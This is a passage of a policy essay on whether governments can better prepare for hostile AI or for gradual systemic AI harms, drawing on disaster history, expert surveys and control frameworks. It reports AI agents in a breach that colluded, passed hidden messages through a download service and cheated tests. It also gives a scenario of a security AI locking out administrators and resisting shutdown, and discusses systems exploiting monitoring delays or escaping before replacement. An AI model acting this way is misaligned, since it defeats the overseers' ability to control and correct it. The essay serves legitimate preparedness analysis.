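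Results were mixed even when an outbreak closely resembled the attack that planners had prepared for. Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, spread to many countries in 2022. A vaccine that the US government had helped develop for smallpox also protected people against mpox, but few doses were ready at first because millions had expired. The government had also stockpiled tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that had worked well in infected animals, but two later trials found that it did not make mpox patients' sores heal faster.

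Reese and Stienstra describe persistent problems with tests, protective equipment and vaccine distribution during COVID-19. In January 2022 GAO added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government activities, citing failings that went back more than a decade.

### What carried over

Measures carried over best when they dealt with effects that different causes share, and worst when they depended on the exact cause. Emergency legislation planned for an influenza pandemic also helped in a coronavirus pandemic because both required the government to act quickly. But an influenza drug blocks a particular part of the influenza virus, so it does nothing against a virus that lacks that part. Even when the causes were similar, a measure did not always carry over. One smallpox product worked against mpox and another did not, and only testing could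 show which one worked.

Organisations that could produce a new response were more useful in unforeseen events than stockpiles of old ones. BARDA could support a vaccine for a virus that did not exist when Congress created the agency, whereas anthrax vaccine could protect only against anthrax. This supports Wildavsky's preference for resilience, but such organisations need a lot of money and several months once an event begins, so stockpiles still matter at first.

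Planners also neglected several capabilities that almost everyone agreed would be useful. FEMA let its exercises decline, and the stockpile's managers did not replace its masks. One explanation is that specific threats attract more political support than general capacity does. Anthrax vaccine also had a manufacturer with a strong interest in selling it, while no company depended on FEMA's exercises. Three cases can't establish this as a rule, but they show that a capability useful in every emergency may still get no money from any programme.

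An all-hazards label is weak evidence of readiness. In July 2005, GAO classified 30 capabilities as common to all hazards, and many of them failed the following month. A better test for AI emergencies would be whether people had used a capability recently, on roughly the scale required, and under similar conditions. For example, a backup communications system for a large AI incident would have to work without the networks that the incident had disabled.

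### Limits of the comparison

These three cases are a biased sample. They are well known because something went badly wrong, and plans that work rarely lead to a public inquiry. Investigators also know what happened, so the need for more boats or gowns looks more obvious to them than it did beforehand. A government that had bought everything its inquiries later recommended might have run out of money before the disaster.

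The planners also had far more experience than AI planners do. Hurricanes and epidemics had struck many times, so officials knew that people would need shelter, hospitals and information. No one has a comparable record for a large AI emergency, so a list of common functions might leave out an important one.

The most important difference is that none of these events involved an opponent more capable than the planners. The anthrax attacker was a single person, and a hurricane's path does not depend on which levees are weak. The coronavirus came closest to being an opponent that adapts. In January 2022, US regulators restricted two antibody treatments because the drugs no longer worked against Omicron, the dominant variant. But the virus changed through random mutation and selection. It could not study the government's plans or choose which treatment to defeat, whereas the opponent in the two-site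 model could choose where to attack.

The cases are therefore better evidence about unforeseen systemic consequences than about hostile AI. The response to terrorism gives a little evidence of how an opponent changes even familiar work. Firefighters still fought fires and searched for survivors after 2001, but fire departments told GAO that they had changed how they entered the scene of an emergency, because an attacker might have left a second bomb to kill the rescuers.

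## Which target is more tractable

Few authors argue outright that one kind of AI emergency is easier to prepare for than the other, but their work contains premises for both positions. The argument that hostile AI is easier to prepare for starts from what any such system would need to keep operating, while the argument for systemic consequences starts from safeguards that already limit failures nobody predicted. Neither argument depends on which kind of emergency is more likely or worse.

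### The argument for hostile AI

1. Almost any hostile AI system needs computing power, access to networks, and money or human help, whatever its goal.
2. People control the supply of these things and can cut it off.
3. Security agencies already have authority to act against dangerous opponents, and they hold exercises.
4. Preparing for hostile AI would therefore avert a good deal of harm.

The claim about needs follows from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, and it means planners don't have to guess the system's goal. Gruetzemacher thinks a system would need all five kinds of infrastructure on his list to operate worldwide, but only some of them to survive in one region. A smaller system needs much less. A swarm of weak agents on home computers can do without factories and robots, and planners can know that it needs processors without knowing which ones it is using. Gruetzemacher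 concedes that responders may be unable to identify the system or what it depends on, and may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately.

A supporter can reply that a system needs more hardware as it tries to do more. It runs slowly if it hides on household devices, and it has to return to large, visible facilities to run factories. This is a good answer for a system that is trying to grow, but a poor one for a system that needs little hardware to do its damage, for example by sending a forged order to a power company.

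*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that extinction caused by rogue AI should not be a global priority, but one of its reasons supports the claim that people control the supply. The paper argues that AI systems can't maintain themselves, because people mine the metals, build the chip factories and power stations, and lay the cables. Companies would have to automate all of this before a superintelligent system could get rid of humanity and keep running. If the paper is right that each major step would be a checkpoint where people could intervene, planners can use those checkpoints.

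This dependence protects people from extinction better than from damage. A system that needs electricity has a reason to keep power stations running, but no reason to avoid damaging a bank. It might also persuade people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues would use training and software against manipulation, much as organisations do against phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords), but phishing still succeeds. People also rely on the same power and networks, so once a system has spread, cutting it off cuts them off too. This is largely why Vermeer's last-resort options look so poor.

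The premise that people can cut off the supply is most likely to hold while a system still runs in one data centre, provided someone notices in time. In July 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents were again misusing its download service.

Governments have armies, police and cybersecurity agencies, and the Robot Insurgency exercise showed that officials can rehearse an AI attack. But governments mostly lack authority for the specific measures a response would involve, and the exercise was a two-hour discussion that could not test whether any of them would work. Judging by the record of plans to keep governments running after a disaster, Gruetzemacher suspects that government plans for a nationwide loss of infrastructure are weak. He also says his framework barely discusses international coordination, although no country could manage a widely spread system alone without violating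 other countries' sovereignty.

A supporter can treat these gaps as an opportunity, because where no procedure exists, a first draft may help more than any later refinement and costs little to write. But low cost doesn't guarantee a finished plan. A year after the inexpensive Hurricane Pam exercise, FEMA still had only a draft.

The most serious objection to the argument is that the worst cases may be beyond any response. Gruetzemacher accepts this for events where regaining control is impossible, and proposes making such events rarer. Experts would list every situation from which people could not recover, then find measures that would make recovery possible. For example, he would require two people to authenticate in person before restarting a power plant through its physical shutdown controls. He says the list would have to be exhaustive and that he does not know which organisation could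 manage the work. An exhaustive list is probably unattainable against an opponent more capable than the planners.

An incomplete list could still help, because each route engineers close leaves the system with riskier ones. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system might gamble on one of these if it knows its developers will soon replace it. Such an attempt would be more likely to fail, but the system's willingness to make it weakens his argument that strong defences would deter attempts.

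### The argument for systemic consequences

1. Planners can limit harm without predicting its cause.
2. Stock markets and power grids already have safeguards that do this.
3. Small failures are frequent, so people can learn which safeguards work.
4. The safeguards are cheap enough for governments and companies to adopt.
5. Preparing for systemic consequences would therefore avert a good deal of harm.

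The first premise has the best historical support, since general capabilities carried over from one emergency to another when people had maintained them. Its weakness is that it doesn't limit which events to prepare for. "Systemic consequences" covers a five-minute market crash, a decade of fading skills and a decline of trust in elections. An agency told to prepare for all of them couldn't justify rejecting any purchase, because almost any public spending makes society more resilient to something.

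Planners can define a target by specifying a function that must be maintained. "Hospitals must be able to treat emergency patients for two weeks without computers" is as definite as the description of attackers that nuclear plants use. But this approach only covers the loss of services. People could gradually lose their political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, while every service keeps running.

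Market halts and automatic grid disconnection show that such safeguards can work. Each relies on a simple measurement, such as a share index or grid frequency, and on an operator with the authority to stop the system. AI agents that buy parts for factories, plan hospital shifts and trade electricity have no such measurement in common, and no single body oversees them.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts who should deal with various risks. The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but assigned some to other groups. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many organisations share responsibility, none may accept it. More data would not settle some disagreements that the paper attributes to values, such as whether companies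 that supply computing power should answer for harm caused by interacting AI systems.

Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system, so no single body would have to be in charge. This could work well within each sector but would leave gaps between them. The 2010 flash crash, for example, spread within minutes from futures contracts to individual shares, which a different US regulator oversaw.

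The premise about feedback is strong for fast failures, because AI systems go wrong all the time in small ways that people can learn from, even though no one can practise on a global takeover. Gruetzemacher cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, as a good example of coordination that emerges from the agents' interactions. People learn much less from slow losses, such as employees forgetting how to do a job, because these cause no incident until the employees have to do it.

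Jedlička expects people to resist changes they dislike, so public opposition might still alert people to slow harm. It would be an unreliable warning, because he also argues that people react to their interpretation of a technology as well as to its actual effects. They might protest against a harmless use of AI and welcome an assistant that was eroding their skills.

The argument is weakest on cost. A company can usually afford spare staff and a second supplier, but a competitor that does without them can charge less. Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem among AI developers. A developer that slows down to make its model safer pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to others.

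Regulation, liability and compulsory insurance can correct this. Saeri and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries already combine such measures, but they consider the equivalents for AI new or missing. Until governments adopt them, a careful company will be at a disadvantage. Companies under competitive pressure also have a reason to lobby for weaker rules, so developers and regulators, the two groups with the most responsibility, could both become less careful.

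### Which preparations are politically cheap

Gruetzemacher claims that circuit breakers, unlike escalating measures, would be politically easy to introduce now. If he is right, this is a large advantage of preparing for systemic consequences.

He supports this by analogy, saying legislators would be extending an idea already used in stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors. He gives no figures for either kind of measure and no example of a government trying to introduce either for AI.

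The analogy is convincing for small measures. A limit on how many orders a purchasing agent can place in an hour is an ordinary business control that a company can install without anyone's permission. But Gruetzemacher's national and international circuit breakers, such as industry-wide shutdowns, would require new laws and treaties, and they would give officials much the same powers as the middle steps of his escalation ladder. The ladder's bottom step, however, includes isolating a single system, which a developer can do on its own computers.

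Political opposition to a measure therefore seems to depend more on how much it would shut down than on whether the AI system is hostile. A circuit breaker annoys people whenever it interrupts something harmless, and China's regulator abandoned one after four days. A power to close data centres disrupts nothing until it is used, although people may reasonably object to a government having it.

### Whether slow harm is too complex to track

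Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her accumulative hypothesis is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because a simple story about one superintelligent system leaves out most of the ways AI affects society. A model that includes them can help people decide what to monitor. She wants monitoring to track critical thresholds, measure how harms compound and detect early signs of instability.

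The reply is persuasive about which model is more realistic, but the problem that model describes may be very hard to solve. Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers do not yet know which early signals would show that a society is close to losing its ability to correct itself. They would also have to check their models against historical data and controlled experiments, and she leaves setting thresholds to other work.

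Risks can interact in too many ways for any government to study them all closely. Her thought experiment has five groups of risks, which makes 10 pairs that could affect each other, but the survey by Saeri and colleagues has 24 risks, which makes 276 pairs, before counting interactions among three or more.

Preparation may not require knowing which of the 276 interactions caused a decline in ability, because regular trials of working without AI would reveal the decline either way. This answers the objection about complexity better than Kasirzadeh's own reply does, but it works only for abilities that someone has thought to measure.

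Good measurements might still not lead to action. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958, and governments have responded slowly.

### Barak's review of bad outcomes

The comparison between climate change and AI also appears in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 Windows on Theory essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI. Barak contrasts the quick reaction to COVID-19 with the slow reaction to climate change, and worries that AI risk may prove "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not."

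He imagines that the arrival of very capable AI has gone badly and asks what could have happened. He reviews five overlapping families of scenarios:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- AI systems escape control and disempower people or cause mass harm.
- A small group of people takes power in a democracy.
- Authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
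- Many problems combine into a "hot mess" with no single cause.

If things go badly, Barak guesses it will be through a hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres, so companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret programme, each country fears the other, and one of them eventually decides to strike first.

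Barak considers a deliberate AI takeover less likely, though he doesn't rule it out. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning they break rules or misread instructions while working on their assigned task, but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another, because a monitor and the system it watches won't conspire. The Hugging Face breach only partly fits this view. The agents were trying to pass their assigned tests, but hundreds of them, each with its own task, worked together in ways their instructions didn't allow.

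If he is right, AI monitors and defenders could make hostile AI considerably more tractable. Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, partly because it could give hospitals and city halls the constant protection they can't afford now. More generally, he suggests that defence could win in many settings if intelligence grows with computing power and well-intentioned people have more of it. Both possibilities depend on defending systems that can be trusted.

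He wants restrictions on AI to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks", because he fears that broad ones would concentrate power. He is writing about limits on AI systems and who may use them, not about planning targets. Planners who applied the same rule would prepare for a failure of the payment network rather than a general decline of society, and for a particular hacking ability rather than an unspecified takeover.

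They would also exclude the outcome Barak thinks most likely, the hot mess, because he calls it unpredictable by nature. A government could get round this by planning for the hot mess's components. Barak lists several that would be destabilising but not catastrophic, including sudden swings between deploying AI widely and restricting it, and safety incidents that cause fear. For some of these, a government could set a measurable target, such as restoring a service within a day of an AI failure, without predicting how they would combine.

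### The five tests

The tests of specification, warning, measures, authority and rehearsal give different results for fast and slow systemic harm. Fast harm, such as a flash crash, spreads within seconds or days, while slow harm, such as the loss of skills, takes years. The grades in the table are judgements, since no one has data that would settle them.

| Test | Hostile AI | Fast systemic harm | Slow systemic harm |
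|---|---|---|---|
| Can planners specify the event? | Fair: they can list its needs but not its methods | Good: clear in a known network, such as a market or grid | Poor: no clear beginning |
| Does it give usable warning? | Fair: signs appear in tests, but a system may hide them | Fair: clear signals, but sometimes only seconds to act | Poor: years to act, but no agreed signal |
| Do measures exist? | Fair: isolation can work locally, but worldwide options are speculative | Good: markets and grids already use automatic interruptions | Fair: staff can practise manual work, but this does not protect political influence |
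| Who has authority, and at what cost? | Poor: no agreed threshold, and national measures do great harm | Fair: clear inside one sector, unclear between sectors | Poor: no clear owner, and slack costs money every year |
| Can anyone test the plan? | Fair: exercises are possible, but not against a more capable opponent | Good: simulations and real halts provide evidence | Fair: a company can switch off its AI for a day, but a country can't |

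Fast systemic harm does at least as well as hostile AI on every test, and hostile AI does at least as well as slow systemic harm. The order therefore stays the same however much weight planners give to each test. Different grades could change it, however. For example, someone who thinks hostile systems will hide all signs of their intentions would grade hostile AI as poor on warning, and someone impressed by manual exercises would grade slow harm higher.

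Tractability also varies widely within each column of grades. A hostile system that is still in one data centre is about as tractable as a market crash, because its operator can isolate it, has the right to do so and can practise beforehand. A hostile system that has spread around the world would get a poor grade on almost every test. Fast systemic harm would lose most of its good grades if it spread through a new network of AI agents with no circuit breakers or regulator. Tractability may therefore depend as much on how far the harm has spread, and how well people know the network it is spreading through, as on whether the AI system is hostile.

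### What experts expect

A ranking by tractability leaves out how likely and how severe each event is, and experts have long disagreed about both. In an August 2020 survey, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and gave probabilities for how it had happened. The choices were a takeover by a single superintelligent system, several AI systems seeking influence, systems pursuing easily measured goals instead of what people want, a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

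The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for a catch-all category of other scenarios. Individual answers varied far more, and every scenario got a probability of 70% or higher from at least one researcher. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They answered before ChatGPT existed, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but like Barak they gave the most weight to a catch-all. This is partly because a catch-all contains so many possibilities, which also makes it hard to use as a planning target.

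The survey by Saeri and colleagues is much more recent and covers less extreme harm. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in autumn 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would, within five years, cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate assuming no new safeguards and another assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts.

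| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 43% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | about 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

The last column shows each fall as a share of the original probability. These shares don't clearly favor either target. The probability of misalignment, the category closest to hostile AI, falls by nearly half. Of the two structural risks, competition falls by a larger share than misalignment and concentration of power by a smaller one.

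The figures are weak evidence about tractability. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was, and they point out that high estimates have more room to fall. Each expert also imagined different safeguards, which could include prevention as well as preparedness. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and some of the uncertainty ranges are wide.

The survey may also understate slow harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change reaching the threshold for catastrophe. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' main concerns but only twentieth in severity. The absolute figures could be too high, because AI specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than forecasters with a good record do.

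*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that leading experts see the risk of AI takeover as substantial, and describes it as much more neglected than it should be. If a response is possible, neglect can make spending on it more effective, because the first good plan for an emergency usually helps more than the tenth.

### How probability and severity can reverse the order

Suppose a government can spend the same amount preparing for each kind of event. The figures below are invented. The expected benefit is again *p* × *S* × *r*, where *p* is the probability of the event, *S* is the harm it would cause, and *r* is the share of that harm the spending would avert.

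| Event | *p* | *S* | *r* | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI | 2% | $50 trillion | 2% | $20 billion |
| Fast systemic harm | 20% | $500 billion | 10% | $10 billion |
| Slow systemic harm | 30% | $5 trillion | 0.5% | $7.5 billion |

Fast systemic harm is five times as tractable as hostile AI, but preparing for hostile AI has twice the expected benefit because the harm is so much greater. The ranking is sensitive to the estimates. If the probability of hostile AI is below 1%, fast systemic harm ranks first, and at 0.5% hostile AI ranks last. If a slow loss of human influence is permanent, people might consider it as bad as the hostile event. Raising its *S* to $50 trillion would increase the expected benefit of preparing for it to $75 billion and put it first.

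Using a single value of *r* for all hostile events can also be badly misleading. Suppose the 2% consists of a 1.5% chance of a recoverable event that does $2 trillion of harm and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable one that does $194 trillion. The average harm is still $50 trillion. If response plans avert 10% of the harm in the recoverable case and none in the unrecoverable case, their expected benefit is only $3 billion, and hostile AI ranks last.

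If the government instead hardened its infrastructure and averted just 2% of the harm in the unrecoverable case, the expected benefit would be $19.4 billion. In this example, the case for putting hostile AI first depends almost entirely on whether hardening can reduce the harm from a system that no one could otherwise stop. For someone who believes that no preparation can, the severity of those cases is a reason to spend on prevention but not on preparedness.

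Some people treat extinction as infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They object that no one sets priorities this way, and note that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes. The objection is right about infinite values but does not apply to the table, where the harm from hostile AI is finite and its probability is 2%. Infinite values would not settle the choice between planning targets anyway, because slow systemic harm might also end in extinction.

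Richards and colleagues also argue that attention is limited, and that focusing on extinction could weaken work on known harms, while focusing on known harms would not weaken work on extinction. The last claim is doubtful, because an official who spends the year on biased hiring software has less time to plan how to isolate data centres. It would be true only if work on known harms also made a hostile system easier to stop. Training people to resist manipulation would probably do that, but correcting biased software probably would not.

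## Measures that serve both targets and measures that conflict

Planners may not have to choose between preparing for hostile AI and preparing for unforeseen systemic consequences if enough measures help with both. A hospital that can treat patients without computers is better off whether a hostile system or a faulty update has disabled its computers. On this view, a government should fund these shared measures before debating which target to prioritize.

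A shared measure may do less against each kind of event than a specialised one, so it isn't always the best use of money. In the invented example that compared expected benefits, a fixed sum was worth $20 billion if the government spent it on preparing for hostile AI, $10 billion if on fast systemic harm and $7.5 billion if on slow systemic harm. Suppose the same sum could buy a shared measure that is half as effective against each event. Its expected benefit would be $18.75 billion, slightly less than preparing for hostile AI alone. But if the probability of hostile AI were 0.5% instead of 2%, the shared measure would be worth $11.25 billion, more than any specialised one. Shared measures are therefore most attractive to planners who are unsure of the probabilities.

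### Limiting what an AI system can do

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlling an AI system's surroundings instead of trying to discover its motives. Researchers do not agree on which abilities would let a system escape control, or how strong those abilities would have to be, but operators can already decide where a system runs and what it can reach. These limits apply equally to a system with a hidden goal and to one that simply malfunctions. For example, some early language models explained the word "distribute" when asked about an unrelated and very rare string of characters.

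The framework has three parts:

1. The deployment context is the system's task and the environment in which it does it. Operators decide whether the context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before anyone could respond. They then examine how a failure could reach connected systems.
2. Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access or an email account. Operators ask whether the task requires each one, work out what else the system could do with it, and restrict it as far as they can.
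3. Permissions are what the system may do with its affordances. Operators grant the minimum that the task requires, and weigh the benefit of anything more against the loss of human oversight.

Operators also have to allow for an advanced system persuading its users to grant it more affordances or permissions.

Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can read posts on a social media site but cannot publish any. A company could use it to summarise customers' complaints. The system could not spread a false rumour from the company's account, even if it had a hidden goal, developed a fault or got caught in an endless exchange with another company's AI system.

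It is hard to work out everything an affordance makes possible. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a download service, which OpenAI had not expected. They also exploited unknown flaws, which even a careful list of possible uses would have missed.

Stix and colleagues expect the limits to weaken over time. Limits make a system less useful, so companies and governments will be tempted to loosen them, and more advanced systems may find ways around them. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause a loss of control. They argue that this loss would very probably happen eventually, because no one can guarantee that a system will never malfunction.

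That conclusion depends on a probability that they do not estimate. If each use of such a system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of control, the chance of at least one loss of control over 1,000 uses would be about 63%. If the chance per use were 1 in a million, the chance over 1,000 uses would be about 0.1%. The argument is still a good reason to have an emergency plan as well as limits.

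### Checking whether anyone can stop the system in time

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method safety engineers use to find hazards in complicated systems. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a process under control, which can happen even if every part works. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to an imaginary AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. The paper bases the company on public documents from real developers.

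The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts define the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, including the orders each person or system can give and the information that comes back.
3. They ask how each order could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time.
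4. They work out what could cause each of these problems, such as a delayed warning or an order that never arrives.

Carlucci and colleagues examine the command to shut down an agent, among other orders. A company's safety team might give this command only after the agent has done damage, because an alert sat in a queue or approval took too long. In the company they describe, people see an alert about 30 minutes after an agent finishes, and some agents work for a whole day. An agent that did something dangerous in its first minute could therefore go unreviewed for more than 24 hours, unless an automatic control blocked it sooner. The company could slow the agent down or hold back its output until the checks are complete.

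This would help whatever the agent's motive. But a hostile system that knew about the delay could exploit it, so planners should design for the longest delay rather than the average.

Carlucci and colleagues also use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary changes can add up to a failure. For example, staff might grant more and more exceptions to the rules while AI-written code accumulates faster than reviewers can check it. The method is useful for studying a slow loss of oversight, but it is less suitable for hostile AI because it assumes that no one is trying to defeat the controls.

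A planner cannot use either method to decide how to divide a budget. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank the hazards they found, because the necessary data on incidents and monitoring are not public. They also acknowledge that other analysts might draw the diagram differently and find other hazards.

### Central and distributed oversight

Kasirzadeh would divide oversight between two tiers instead of choosing one target. A central tier would supervise the development of advanced AI, much as international bodies try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It would monitor developers, set strict rules and coordinate the response to an emergency. She wants a central body for this because the effects of advanced AI could spread too quickly for separate regulators to coordinate a response. The other tier, her network of sector monitors, would look for harm that accumulates.

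The tiers would be most useful if they shared information. Suppose hospital regulators notice that staff can no longer plan their shifts without a particular AI model, while the central body learns that the model has failed a safety test and its developer may have to withdraw it. Someone has to combine the two reports to see that hospitals need a backup before the model is withdrawn.

Kasirzadeh explains who should monitor risks more clearly than who should act on them. She doesn't say which tier would decide in a case like this, or how governments should divide money between the tiers.

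### Making a shutdown survivable

Shutting down networks or power to stop an AI system could kill people who depend on them. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare by arranging backup supplies of food, medicine and power so that people could survive a shutdown. He calls this resilience to containment. He also mentions natural gas, since losing it in midwinter could be especially dangerous in a cold country. The players in the RAND exercise asked for similar backups.

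Gruetzemacher mainly argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know people will survive it. In the earlier shutdown example, responders who were 25% sure that a hostile system was loose should have acted only if they expected it to do more than $1.6 trillion of further damage. If backup supplies halved the cost of the shutdown, this threshold would fall to $800 billion.

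A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If responders order shutdowns when they are only 25% sure, and that estimate is accurate, three out of four such shutdowns will be mistakes. Each mistake would do less harm than before, but the public might stop cooperating after several of them.

Gruetzemacher thinks that only adversarial incidents benefit in this way, because circuit breakers for accidental incidents do not need a leader's approval. This seems too strict, since officials would have to order some of his national circuit breakers. Engineers could also make even an automatic breaker more sensitive if an interruption did less harm. Backup supplies would also help directly if an accident involving AI cut off food or power, which is why they fit well into all-hazards planning.

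### Defensive AI and dependence

Some measures reduce one danger but increase the other. A hostile AI system may act too fast for people to stop it, so defenders have good reason to let AI tools monitor networks and block intruders. But such tools can also lock out staff, and the organisations that use them come to depend on them.

The review by Stix and colleagues includes a scenario about this, "CyberChain Reaction", by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. Organisations across the United States adopt a security AI because it greatly reduces the number of incidents. The AI is trying to protect the country throughout, but it begins to treat human delays as a risk, locks out administrators and responds to shutdown attempts as threats. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. Engineers struggle to remove the AI because it is embedded in backups and firmware, the software built into devices.

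Stix and colleagues estimate that this would cost between $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion. They calculated what two past hurricanes would have cost if the storms had hit the whole United States equally hard. The range is too wide to be much use for budgeting, and the comparison may exaggerate the damage, since hurricanes also destroy buildings.

Defending networks without AI would also have serious drawbacks. At the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, people review only tens of cases a week, so AI models do nearly all the monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues still list two situations as hazards. In one, people see important monitoring data only after automated tools have filtered it, and in the other, a company depends so heavily on a system that it cannot safely shut it down.

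Defensive AI provides speed and most of the monitoring, but planners who adopt it lose some ability to manage without it. One compromise is to keep administrator accounts that the tool cannot revoke and to practise running the network without it. This makes the tool easier to remove, but an opponent that stole one of those accounts could switch off the defence.

### Shutdown powers and concentrated authority

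A hostile system could spread while officials argue about who is allowed to stop it. Giving one office the power to close data centres and networks would save time, but a government could use that power against its critics or keep it after the emergency. Either abuse would add to the surveillance and loss of rights in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. The office would also be a target, because a hostile system could forge the office's orders and switch off the computers defending against the attack.

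Inside AI companies, the more immediate problem may be that no one clearly has enough authority. Carlucci and colleagues found that published documents describe a safety team that can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no one with a corresponding power to reduce a model's use. The documents mention that models can be paused or restricted, but not who would decide to do so. Companies may have assigned this responsibility privately, but outsiders cannot check.

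Sharing the power to approve a shutdown can reduce mistakes as well as abuse. In an example with invented figures, three officials decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of approving a necessary shutdown and a 5% chance of approving an unnecessary one.

| Who must approve | Chance of approving a necessary shutdown | Chance of approving an unnecessary shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 90% | 5% |
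| All three officials | 73% | 0.01% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 0.7% |

Requiring any two of three officials to agree to a shutdown works better than relying on one, both when a shutdown is necessary and when it isn't. However, it takes longer, and a single false report could still mislead all three.

Strong shutdown powers save time in the first hours, when a hostile system may be easiest to contain, but they also create a risk of abuse. The law could make the powers expire after three days unless the legislature renewed them, though a hostile system might wait until they expired.

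### A few secure providers or many

A few AI providers are easier to guard than many. Suppose one provider with excellent security has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, while each of ten smaller providers has a 5% chance, independently of the others. If all ten hold copies of a dangerous model, a thief needs to break into only one, and the chance of at least one breach in a given year is about 40%. A few data centres would also be easier to shut down in an emergency.

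The advantage is less clear if the danger is losing a service that everyone uses, because all of a single provider's customers would lose it at once, like the ten hospitals that shared a scheduling system.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes this problem in British finance. A few companies supply the most capable AI models, and they depend on even fewer infrastructure suppliers. If a widely used model fails, every bank that relies on it could have trouble at the same time. According to the paper, major AI and cloud providers are likely to come under the UK's Critical Third Parties regime, which lets financial regulators supervise suppliers that many firms depend on. Supervision could make these providers more reliable, but banks would still depend on the same few companies.

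Using more providers may help less than it seems. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that apparently different models can share weaknesses. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a larger one and may pass on its flaws. An opponent that discovered such a flaw could use it against several providers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a similar danger when several AI agents use the same model and check one another's work. The agents may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would make it look correct.

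*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents in financial markets failed at the same time when they faced adversarial information. These failures produced a tracking error, a measure of how far something strays from the value it should follow, five to seven times as large as random noise alone would produce. According to the paper, deploying more models from more providers does not address the main cause, the models' shared assumptions. This is a serious problem for planners who rely on a diversity of models, though one study of markets cannot show that hospital or power systems would fail in the same way.

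In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) caution against assuming that relying on a single algorithm is dangerous just because relying on a single crop is. They doubt, for example, that using one algorithm for all hiring or lending decisions makes some people more likely to be rejected everywhere. Their argument is mainly about how algorithms treat individuals, so it does little to address the worry that a single fault could stop many services at once.

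A planner who relies on a few secure AI providers cannot continue when they fail, but using many means accepting less security at each one and may help little if their models share the same flaws. Paper records or older software would be a more dependable backup than another AI model because they are much less likely to fail for the same reason.

### Secrecy and learning from incidents

Organisations learn from one another's accidents only if they hear about them. But a detailed report of how an AI system escaped control could also help another system do the same, especially one that can search the internet. The agents in the Hugging Face breach had read the paper describing their test and used it to plan how to cheat. AI developers already keep some information from their models for this reason. The company that Carlucci and colleagues describe does not tell the monitored model about known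 gaps in the monitoring.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Carlucci and colleagues would also require regular data on how well safeguards are working, such as how much of the agents' activity a company monitors and how quickly staff respond to alerts. Because some of this data could help an attacker, they recommend publishing only totals or edited figures and giving the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

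This is a reasonable compromise, but it has drawbacks. The auditor's files would be valuable to an opponent, and hospitals or power companies might never learn the details they need to protect themselves. Developers could publish more once they had fixed a weakness, as software companies often do, but anyone who had not installed the fix would then be in greater danger.

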